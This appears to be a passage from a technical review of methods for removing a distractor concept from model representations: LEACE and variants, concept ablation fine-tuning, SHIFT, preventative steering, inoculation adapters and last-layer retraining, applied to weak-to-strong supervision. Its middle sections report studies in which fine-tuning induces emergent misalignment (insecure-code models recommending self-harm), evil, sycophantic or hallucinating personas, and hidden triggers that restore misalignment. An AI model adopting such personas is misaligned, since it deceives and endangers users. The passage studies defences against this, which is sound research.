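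Neither method hid the tube from a neural network. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees by construction. But anyone who knew the diagnosis could still predict which patients had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771.

Oracle subtraction, which regresses medical embeddings on the attribute and keeps the residual, made tubes easier to detect. A neural network's score for detecting them among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The average difference between images with and without a tube mostly reflects the diagnosis, so subtracting it from every image with a tube overcorrects within each diagnosis and creates a new difference for the network to detect.

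The second dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling or wearing lipstick. The researchers tested four general-purpose image models on 85 pairs of a task and an erased attribute, and in most pairs the two were only weakly associated. After LEACE, linear classifiers on new images scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the erased attribute, averaged over the pairs, while neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. By the paper's measure, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of what a predictor could originally learn about the attribute within a task class.

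In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between images that differ in the erased attribute. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all the pairs, its advantage was not significant under the test the researchers had fixed in advance. They could, however, predict the damage from LEACE using the original activations, explaining more than 90% of the variation between pairs, so an engineer can estimate the damage before erasing anything.

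Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representation of short biographies, then measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised members of the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy in predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representation, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The theorem helps explain these results, because the gap compares people within the same profession, which global guardedness does not constrain. Gender and profession were associated even though the labels were correct. The 0.158 gap is the more relevant one for training a student on an erased representation, since that also means fitting a new classifier.

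### Keeping more of the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes another way to limit the damage. Its method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), adds to LEACE the condition that the activations keep exactly the same covariance with the task label. In the two-coordinate example, both coordinates then contain *y* − 0.8*s*, multiplied by about 2.8 in the first and 2.2 in the second. This makes the surviving signal larger but reveals no new information.

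A feature's size makes no difference to a linear classifier with unconstrained weights, because a large weight can make up for a small feature. The paper proves more generally that if two erasers remove the same directions, unregularized linear classifiers trained afterwards make identical predictions. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all remove the same directions. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained after SPLINCE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

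SPLINCE can help when regularization penalizes large weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters varied how strongly gender was associated with being a professor in a set of biographies, and how strongly language was associated with toxicity in a set of online comments. They erased gender or language, refitted a regularized classifier on correct labels, and tested it on data without that association. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

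SPLINCE can also help when the last layer is not refit. The researchers edited Llama models to rely less on stereotypes when choosing between "he" and "she", while still using factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by about 19 before editing, 7.7 after LEACE, and 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. The researchers have no theory of when preserving the covariance is the right choice, and report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

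Another approach separates the features before erasing one. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure the overlap between two concepts by how much erasing one lowers a probe's score for the other. In the two-coordinate example, least squares explains all the variance in *y* before LEACE and 36% afterwards, so the relative loss is 0.64. Pont and Garth train a transformation to reduce this overlap, then apply an existing eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points across datasets and erasers, with similar leakage. The transformation needs annotations for both the task and the distractor, and the tests did not use a weak supervisor.

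How much erasure removes also depends on how broadly the engineer describes the distractor. LEACE removes one dimension for a yes-or-no distractor, but can remove far more for a detailed description with many coordinates. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which exact erasure completely discards two useful factors, although each has a correlation of only 0.3 with its noisy counterpart in the description. The paper's alternative removes only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold, which keeps both factors but gives up linear guardedness.

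### Training an erased student on weak labels

No published study appears to have erased a distractor from a strong model's representation and then trained it on a weak supervisor's labels. In the closest work, Liu and colleagues train strong students on weak labels from data with spurious correlations, but their remedy is to retrain the student on a selected part of the data, without erasing any features.

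The grader who likes long answers shows what one might expect. In the letters used here, that grader's average label is 0.35*y* + 0.55*s*. After LEACE, everything left in the representation has zero covariance with *s*. The 0.55*s* in the labels therefore gives a linear student no reason to prefer one direction over another, and only the 0.35*y* does. If the correlation between correctness and length is 0.8, least squares gives the remaining feature a weight of 0.35, and the student's score is

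0.35(*y* − 0.8*s*)

Its sign is correct in every case, even though the uncorrected labels are systematically wrong on short correct answers and long wrong ones.

LEACE does better here than hiding length. In the earlier case, 85% of correct answers are short, 85% of wrong answers are long, and a student that cannot see length learns to reject every correct answer. The correlation between correctness and length is −0.7, and LEACE leaves *y* + 0.7*s*. A linear student again gives this feature a weight of 0.35, so it approves the correct answers and rejects the wrong ones. LEACE succeeds because it mixes in just enough length to cancel the grader's bias.

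TC-LEACE fails in the same case, even when the eraser is fitted with perfect labels. It leaves only correctness in the representation, so the student learns the rule backwards, just as it does when length is hidden. Task-conditional guardedness keeps the student's score from varying with length among equally correct answers, but the grader's preference for length can still influence what the student learns about correctness. The global target may be better for a supervisor with a known bias, even though it looked wrong for medical data.

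This argument makes three strong assumptions: the student is linear, the features are exact, and the grader's preference for length is the same for correct and wrong answers. With noisy features, the student would lose margin as described earlier. Any other distractor that the grader follows would keep its full influence unless it overlapped with length. A small neural network could distinguish the four values of *y* − 0.8*s*, learn the more likely label for each, and go back to approving every long answer.

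TC-LEACE also needs reliable task labels, which the engineer lacks in weak-to-strong training. Suppose the engineer uses the grader's approvals instead. Length and correctness are unrelated in the original example, but they are related among the approved answers. Of these, 89% of the short ones are correct, compared with 61% of the long ones, because a short answer has to be good to be approved. The direction TC-LEACE removes therefore contains some correctness, and what it leaves is proportional to *y* + 0.28*s* instead of *y*. The sign still gives correctness, but longer answers now score higher than equally correct short ones, which is the bias the method was supposed to remove. True task labels for a small sample, or for easier questions, would avoid this if the same directions also apply to the hard ones.

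Weak labels cannot harm SPLINCE under unregularized refitting, because it makes the same predictions as LEACE whichever task labels it preserves. With regularization, SPLINCE favours whatever covaries with the weak labels after length is erased, which can include another of the grader's distractors.

SPLINCE also creates a scaling problem. With the original grader, it puts 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6, times *y* into the coordinate that used to hold length. If harder questions reduced the grader's coefficient on correctness to 0.05, the multiplier would be 11. If the grader judged by length alone, SPLINCE would have no solution, because it would have to preserve and remove the same direction.

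An experimenter could test these predictions with little compute by erasing length from a student's last layer and training linear and nonlinear classifiers on weak labels with and without the erasure. Burns and colleagues found that equally accurate labels can lead students to generalize very differently, so the experiment should vary which labels are wrong while holding accuracy fixed. If the argument above is right, LEACE should help a linear student most when the errors follow length and do little for it when they are random.

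### After the network starts to change

The guarantee covers linear predictors applied to the edited activations. If the eraser is applied at a middle layer, the nonlinear layers above it may rebuild the concept. Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed.

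The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions made no difference. Scrubbing with SAL instead raised the loss to 3.24. Grammar is central to predicting text, so scrubbing a narrower distractor might increase the loss less, and the researchers call for experiments on such concepts.

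Fine-tuning can also undo the erasure. An eraser fitted to the frozen network equalizes the average activations for long and short answers, but when training changes the weights below the eraser, those averages can drift apart again. Even with an eraser at every layer, training could make the network encode the concept nonlinearly, which no linear eraser would detect. Belrose and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They also suspect that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

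The nearest evidence on what training can recover comes from *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025). Quirke and Belrose used LEACE on three image datasets to give every class the same average image, then trained networks from scratch on correct labels to predict the class. The networks learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, and making them wider did not remove the problem. Linear erasure can therefore have a lasting effect on nonlinear networks. But Quirke and Belrose erased the concept that the networks were being trained to predict, and the networks had no pretrained knowledge of it.

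They also tried a quadratic version of LEACE, which equalizes the variances and covariances of the classes as well as their averages, but has to apply a different transformation to each class. In two modern architectures, loss stayed high for about 16 epochs and then dropped suddenly, ending below the loss on the unedited images. The networks had learned to recognise traces of the transformations. An eraser that uses the distractor's value for every input can leave similar traces, as one apparently did in the X-rays.

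Neither experiment fine-tunes a pretrained model after erasing a concept from it, so we don't know how quickly a strong student would relearn length from biased labels. The student could still infer length from the original text, and doing so would help it fit those labels. To keep the averages equal, the engineer would have to enforce the constraint throughout fine-tuning, as the weights change.

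## Blocking a distractor while the model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can undo a one-off erasure such as LEACE if using length helps the student fit the labels. Anyone who fine-tunes the whole student therefore has to keep blocking length as the weights change.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for cases where nobody can fix the training data.

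The engineer first looks for directions that might carry the unwanted concept. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model normally, run the copy and the original on the same text, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The other way uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

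*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is a fixed direction, each *f*(*x*) measures how active that feature is on the input *x*, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the *f*s at zero for any one input, which tends to make the features easier to interpret.

Next, a person reads the passages that most activate each candidate and decides whether the model should be using that candidate. In a model trained on insecure code, for example, some candidates responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. This step replaces the distractor labels that LEACE needs. A language model can do this instead, but kh4dien and colleagues found that people were better at it.

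The model then trains with the rejected directions removed. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, who tested CAFT independently, write the step as

*h*′ = *h* − QQᵀ*h*

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the rejected directions. The projection is part of the computation, so it also applies to the gradients on the backward pass. Layers below it get no signal to write more of the concept along these directions, and layers above it receive nothing along them.

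After training, the engineer removes the projection and runs the model normally. This need not undo the effect of blocking the distractor. When a linear layer takes *h*′ as input, plain gradient descent changes its weights only along the inputs it has received, and none of those has a component in the rejected directions. The layer's response to the distractor is therefore the same as it was after pretraining. This is only approximately true for the optimisers and adapters that people use in practice.

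### Pronouns, paired questions and insecure code

kh4dien and colleagues tried CAFT on two tasks with correct but completely confounded labels. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fitted grammatically, while a link between gender and profession pointed to the same answer. In the other, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once, on topics such as sports, sentiment or grammar, and had to answer one and ignore the other. The distractor agreed with the label in every training example, and the researchers reversed the correlation for the test.

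Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most of the question pairs. In some cases accuracy was near 0%, meaning the model almost always followed the distractor. CAFT raised accuracy to near 100% in some of these cases, and sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), reported that removing autoencoder features eliminated the gender cue but succeeded on only 10 of 16 question pairs.

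In one of the failures, the model had to tell a question about subject-verb agreement from a question about pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding features that belonged to only one of these concepts. A distractor closely related to the intended concept, such as a confident tone in a well-argued answer, might cause the same problem.

The third experiment examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write code with security holes may go on to recommend self-harm when asked unrelated questions. With PCA, CAFT cut the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B. Sparse autoencoders helped less here. Removing the directions that researchers had picked by reading worked better than removing random or top-ranked ones, so the human judgement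 helped. CAFT models were also much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that wrote equally insecure code.

These data are also confounded if the intended behaviour is writing insecure code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the prompt used to generate the examples asked for subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, so every example came with a malicious persona. The misalignment did not appear when the same kind of code had an educational purpose.

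An 18-fold reduction in misalignment can sound larger than it is because the rates were low to begin with. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reported misalignment rates in the 32-billion-parameter model of 4.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.5% with CAFT and PCA, and 2.4% with CAFT and autoencoders, counting only coherent answers. The PCA version therefore reduced misalignment eightfold. The abstract of the published paper, also titled *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports a tenfold reduction and no loss of performance on the training distribution. But in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' comparison, CAFT models produced vulnerable code 85% to 87% of the time, compared with 94% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40% for the original model.

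### Later tests of CAFT

Riché and colleagues raise a more general objection to experiments on emergent misalignment. In these experiments the wanted behaviour is narrower than the unwanted one, so any method that limits generalization will look good. Comparing CAFT with training on fewer examples doesn't fully answer this objection, since a method could preserve the narrow skill while blocking all other generalization. The pronoun and question tasks are better evidence because the model had to generalize the intended rule to new examples.

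For their own tests, Riché and colleagues chose pairs of traits that both generalize. In one setup, a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and was supposed to learn the French without becoming misaligned. Across nine setups and five model families, CAFT was worse on average than the best methods at keeping one trait while suppressing the other, though the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers also changed how CAFT finds its directions. They took them from a model trained only on the unwanted trait and had a language model choose among them, so the result may understate how well CAFT could work if a careful person chose the directions.

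Some evidence also suggests that blocked behaviour can return. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled examples to find a direction for misalignment, then removed that direction from the weight gradients instead of the activations. After one pass through the insecure-code data, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned. After a second pass, 3.3% were, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona. Blocking a different direction, found without labels, kept misalignment at zero through three passes.

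They also object to removing a concept from the activations, since the model may need it for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit, where right-leaning posts were overrepresented, raised the probability of right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions by 0.137. A CAFT-style block on the activations only reduced this increase to 0.123. Removing the same direction from the gradients reduced it to 0.061, and the model gave somewhat better financial advice. People had written these posts for their own reasons, so the data in this test is closer to ordinary training data than the data in the others.

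### SHIFT: deleting features after training

An engineer can also let the model learn the distractor and remove it after training. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, which does this with sparse autoencoders. SHIFT estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's predictions. A person then inspects the influential features, and the engineer zeroes out those that look irrelevant to the task. Unlike CAFT's projection, the deletion stays in place when the classifier is in use.

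The researchers tested SHIFT on professional biographies. Every label in the training set was correct, but the set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 influential features. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

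| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the confounded data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
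| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A person with only the confounded labels chose features at least as well as a procedure that used balanced gender labels. Using features rather than individual neurons was important, because the researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons they tried to judge. Retraining the classifier also helped, even on the same confounded data, because it could no longer rely on the deleted features and had to make better use of the others.

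The main weakness is the autoencoder. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a person cannot inspect a distractor that is in the unexplained part.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. They train a classifier on a confounded set, delete a fixed number of features, and compute

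score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

This measure has the same form as PGR, and the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, on it before retraining. In the automatic version, a language model replaces the human, or a probe for the distractor picks the features directly. The language model agreed only moderately with the researchers about which features concerned gender (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and often missed a feature's connection to gender. Using the probe is faster but loses one of SHIFT's main advantages, which is that it doesn't need labels for the distractor.

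Scores can be far lower than 0.86. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) deleted the 20 features most closely tied to gender, using autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. Across four pairs of professions, they reported scores from 0.003 to 0.066 for large autoencoders and combinations of eight smaller ones. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, deleted 55 features from many parts of the network. Combining autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights did especially badly, perhaps because the combination contained many near-copies of the same gender feature and deleting 20 left the rest. An engineer who deletes a few "length" features from a student could easily have the same problem.

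### Adding the unwanted direction instead

Preventative steering is nearly the reverse of CAFT. It adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) study this method with the trait "evil" in *Shifting the Gradient*. They compute a vector *v* as the average activation on evil answers minus the average on answers showing the opposite trait, and add a multiple of *v* at one layer throughout fine-tuning.

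A simplified example shows how this could help. Suppose the training answers contain three units of a trait and the model starts with one. Ordinary fine-tuning adds the other two. If the engineer adds those two units with a vector instead, fine-tuning has nothing left to add to the weights. If the engineer adds four, the model has five, so fine-tuning has to subtract two. Removing the vector then leaves the model with less of the trait than it had at the start.

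The measurements fit this explanation fairly well. At the start of training on evil answers, the gradient pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations slightly towards the trait, but when the vector was added, it pushed them away. After training with the vector, the model scored 33 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92 after training without it. A random vector of the same length barely helped. The method also reduced a trait that the model already had.

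But steering during fine-tuning also suppressed features other than the evil trait. When all the evil answers in the training data were in capital letters, a model fine-tuned without steering wrote 99% of its answers to new questions in capitals, while one fine-tuned with steering wrote only 51% that way. Stronger steering almost eliminated the evil answers, but it also blocked the capitals.

Adding a direction and removing it can both work, and no single account yet explains all the results. The CAFT paper reports the method's effects on the forward pass and on the gradients separately for the insecure-code task. For one model, projecting only on the forward pass worked nearly as well as full CAFT. For the other, it did nothing, while projecting only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Grant and colleagues found that removing the gradient's component along the evil direction hardly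 changed what the model learned (a score of 89.6 against 90.0). Forcing that component to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5 after one pass through the data, but doing so for longer made the model incoherent.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker suppression for other traits. After fine-tuning on sycophantic or made-up answers, three models showed the corresponding trait 89% to 100% of the time. With the strongest steering tested, sycophancy remained at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Steering against hallucination also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61% to 22%. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on the safety benchmarks. General knowledge and coherence scores showed little sign of these safety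 changes, so an engineer would have to test for side effects separately. Each figure comes from a single run.

Inoculation prompting is another way to supply the trait. It tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards, which is the opposite of using a prompt that names the intended feature. It takes little effort, but Riché and colleagues found that it had little effect when a prompt could not elicit the trait. It also left surprising triggers, and even a prompt that told the model not to be evil could bring back the misalignment.

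They propose an alternative called inoculation adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The engineer trains one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freezes it, attaches it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left no such triggers in the three setups where the researchers looked for them, but it retained less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did.

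### What would change with a biased grader

None of these experiments used a weak supervisor. The closest they came to systematic label errors was training on sycophantic or made-up answers, which a careful supervisor would have rejected, and the results were mixed at best. When Riché and colleagues trained a base model on sycophantic answers in capital letters, neither CAFT nor preventative steering suppressed the sycophancy, and inoculation adapters suppressed it only partially.

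Wrong labels will probably cause more trouble than confounded data. On confounded data, a student that uses the intended concept fits every label, so it gains nothing by finding the distractor again. When the grader likes long answers, the student can fit the labels better by using length. In the original example, where all four kinds of answer are equally common, a student that sees only correctness can get its average loss down to 0.63 nats, while one that also uses length can reach 0.44. The gradient therefore pushes the student towards any route around the block throughout training. Even without such an incentive, the persona returned in the second pass through the insecure-code data.

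Even blocking length perfectly would not always be enough, because CAFT does not correct for length's influence on the labels. In the earlier case where most correct answers are short and most wrong ones are long, the student would still learn to reject correct answers. A linear student avoids this with LEACE.

SHIFT has an advantage here because a person only has to recognise that a feature is about length, which is much easier than judging a hard answer. The optional retraining step raised worst-group accuracy from 76% to 89% with correct labels, but it becomes risky with the grader's labels, which would reward the classifier for using any remaining traces of length.

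Preventative steering in its usual form seems poorly suited to this grader. It adds the same vector to every example, whereas the grader's bias raises the score of long answers and lowers the score of short ones. An inoculation adapter can respond differently to each answer. Suppose the engineer trains one to approve long answers and reject short ones, then attaches it while the student learns from the grader. With *c* for correctness and *l* for length as before, the log-odds that the grader approves an answer are

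1.27*c* + 1.67*l*

If the adapter contributes *kl*, the student only has to learn the rest, 1.27*c* + (1.67 − *k*)*l*, which is what remains after the engineer discards the adapter. The student gets correctness right on every answer as long as *k* is between about 0.4 and 2.9, so the engineer needs only a rough idea of how biased the grader is. The result doesn't depend on how common the four kinds of answer are, so it would also hold in the case where CAFT fails.

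No published experiment appears to have tried this. The argument assumes that the student learns the grader's approval rates accurately and that the grader rewards length equally in correct and wrong answers. Harder questions also require a more precise *k*. If the grader's coefficient on correctness fell from 1.27 to 0.1, *k* would have to be within 0.1 of the true bias, and the engineer would need many answers with known correctness to estimate it that closely. The adapter could be trained on easier material, since Riché and colleagues found that adapters trained on unrelated text suppressed a trait about as well as those trained on matching text.

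## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

Erasing and blocking are both meant to stop the student from using length. An engineer can instead let the student learn both length and correctness, then retrain only the last layer. This layer multiplies each feature from the rest of the network by a weight and adds up the results.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed refitting only this layer and called the method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

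1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way, ignoring the distractor.
2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
3. Assemble a small set with equal numbers from every group, where a group is all the examples that share one combination of label and distractor. The researchers keep every example of the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

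In the balanced set the distractor no longer predicts the label, so putting weight on it doesn't help the model predict the label either. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which helps because the set is small. On one benchmark, 2,048 weights were fit on about 500 examples, and leaving out the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) by five points. To use more of the data, the researchers repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

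The large training set needs only ordinary labels. The small one needs a correct label and the distractor's value for every example.

### Biased predictions from good features

That benchmark, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on their expected background, and the other 240 of 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The labels are correct apart from some known mistakes, but the data are confounded because the background usually matches the type of bird.

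Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photos, on versions of this data with weaker and stronger confounding. They then tested it on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the expected background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
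| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The model trained on perfectly confounded data did very badly on ordinary images, but when the background was removed it recognised birds almost as well as a model trained on balanced data, so its features for birds were fine. The researchers also found that a model's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The grader's average label is also a sum, 0.35 times correctness plus 0.55 times length, and refitting the last layer changes coefficients like these.

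This method failed in part of a harder test. The test images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something more complex in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the top half always agreed with the label, networks trained from scratch relied on it completely and got 0% of the worst group right. Networks with a new last layer could still classify the bottom half well when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

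Training on clothes may have contributed little even to the clothing result, since a network trained only on the 0s and 1s did about as well when given a new last layer in the same way. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, the networks learned good features for the bottom half in all three versions. A pretrained student has an advantage over these networks because it may have learned the intended concept before fine-tuning.

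### The original results

The main experiments used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both small by current standards. The table compares ordinary training, DFR and group DRO. Group DRO is an earlier method that gives extra weight to the worst group throughout training, so it needs the distractor's value for every training example. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair and the distractor was gender. Only 1% of the photographs showed blond men.

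| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

All of these datasets are confounded, and none has labels from a weak supervisor. DFR also lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the distractor helps on the common groups.

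The small set should contain examples that the network has not trained on. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7% when the researchers drew the set from the training data. It rose to 89.0% when they left blond men out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. A network's features for a rare example it has trained on differ from its features for a new example of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the old examples does not transfer well to new ones.

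### Balance does most of the work

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that retraining the last layer on held-out examples could help even when those examples were as unbalanced as the training set. If that were generally true, an engineer would not need to know the groups.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with that paper, traces the earlier gains to a comparison model weakened by a poor way of balancing the classes and, on Waterbirds, to a held-out set that was better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the two sets separately and gave the ordinarily trained model the same total amount of data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did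 harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a model with its last layer retrained at a given balance scored much like a model trained at that balance from the start.

Hill and colleagues used the datasets' standard labels, but their finding agrees with the grader example, where refitting on the same grader's labels restores the old weights.

### Features that don't reach the last layer

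DFR can only reweight the features the last layer receives. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on correctly labelled photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases in the training set, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Among lesions without a patch, DFR raised accuracy on malignant cases from 64% to 86% but lowered it on benign cases from 94% to 78%.

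After DFR, 96% of the last layer's weights were zero. Some of the surviving neurons responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch instead when one was present. A last layer can change how much such a neuron counts, but it cannot separate the two signals. Le and colleagues caution that their maps of what each neuron responds to may be inaccurate. The patch still affected the model's predictions, though, since the model was more accurate with a patch than without one in both classes. The team had pasted the patches onto the malignant images, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting.

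Kirichenko and colleagues report a similar limit. When shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet network classifies images by shape only 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their original texture raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

Information missing from the last layer may still be present in earlier layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of frozen image models. With plenty of balanced data, the best earlier layer scored 94.0% on Waterbirds, against 93.9% for the last layer, and was 6.3 points better on a version of CelebA with several distractors. With at most 3% of the balanced data, its advantage grew to 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 points on that version of CelebA, and was 3.4 points on ordinary CelebA.

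They also fitted the classifiers on the original confounded data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was then 56% for the last layer and 82% for the best earlier layer. However, finding that layer required a validation set with correct labels and a different mix of groups. The advantage was also smaller in vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of a language model.

Another option is to use features from every layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected the most useful of these with balanced data and fitted the final classifier to them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On a second set of skin images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers.

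### From correct labels to weak ones

A weak supervisor provides neither the group labels nor the reliable correctness labels that DFR needs for its small set. Length is easy to measure, but the groups also depend on whether each answer is correct, which the grader can't reliably judge. Balancing the set by the grader's approvals would also leave the grader's errors in it.

The first stage of DFR does seem to survive weak labels. On a selection of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared several ways to combine fine-tuning with a linear probe on the final activations, which amounts to a new last layer. They report these average accuracies:

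| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the correct labels easier for a linear classifier to predict, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of students fine-tuned on weak labels and used without further training, so those students' last layers were not making the best use of their features. Burns and colleagues note that this resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues found on confounded data.

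But the last step used true labels, so 78% is not a weak-to-strong result. It shows what fine-tuning on weak labels can achieve when trusted labels are also available. Fine-tuning may also have made the small supervisor's mistakes easier to read, which the comparison does not measure.

EleutherAI tried probes without any true labels, using Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. The researchers fitted two kinds of probe to the supervisor's labels, logistic regression and a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours, both on activations from the middle of the pretrained student. They then used the probes in three ways:

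- as classifiers in their own right;
- as filters, dropping the 10% of training examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label;
- as relabellers, training a fresh student on the probe's predictions.

All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes beat the fine-tuned student on a few datasets. Trying other layers and settings did not clearly improve the results. Having the fine-tuned student relabel its own training data twice did not consistently help either.

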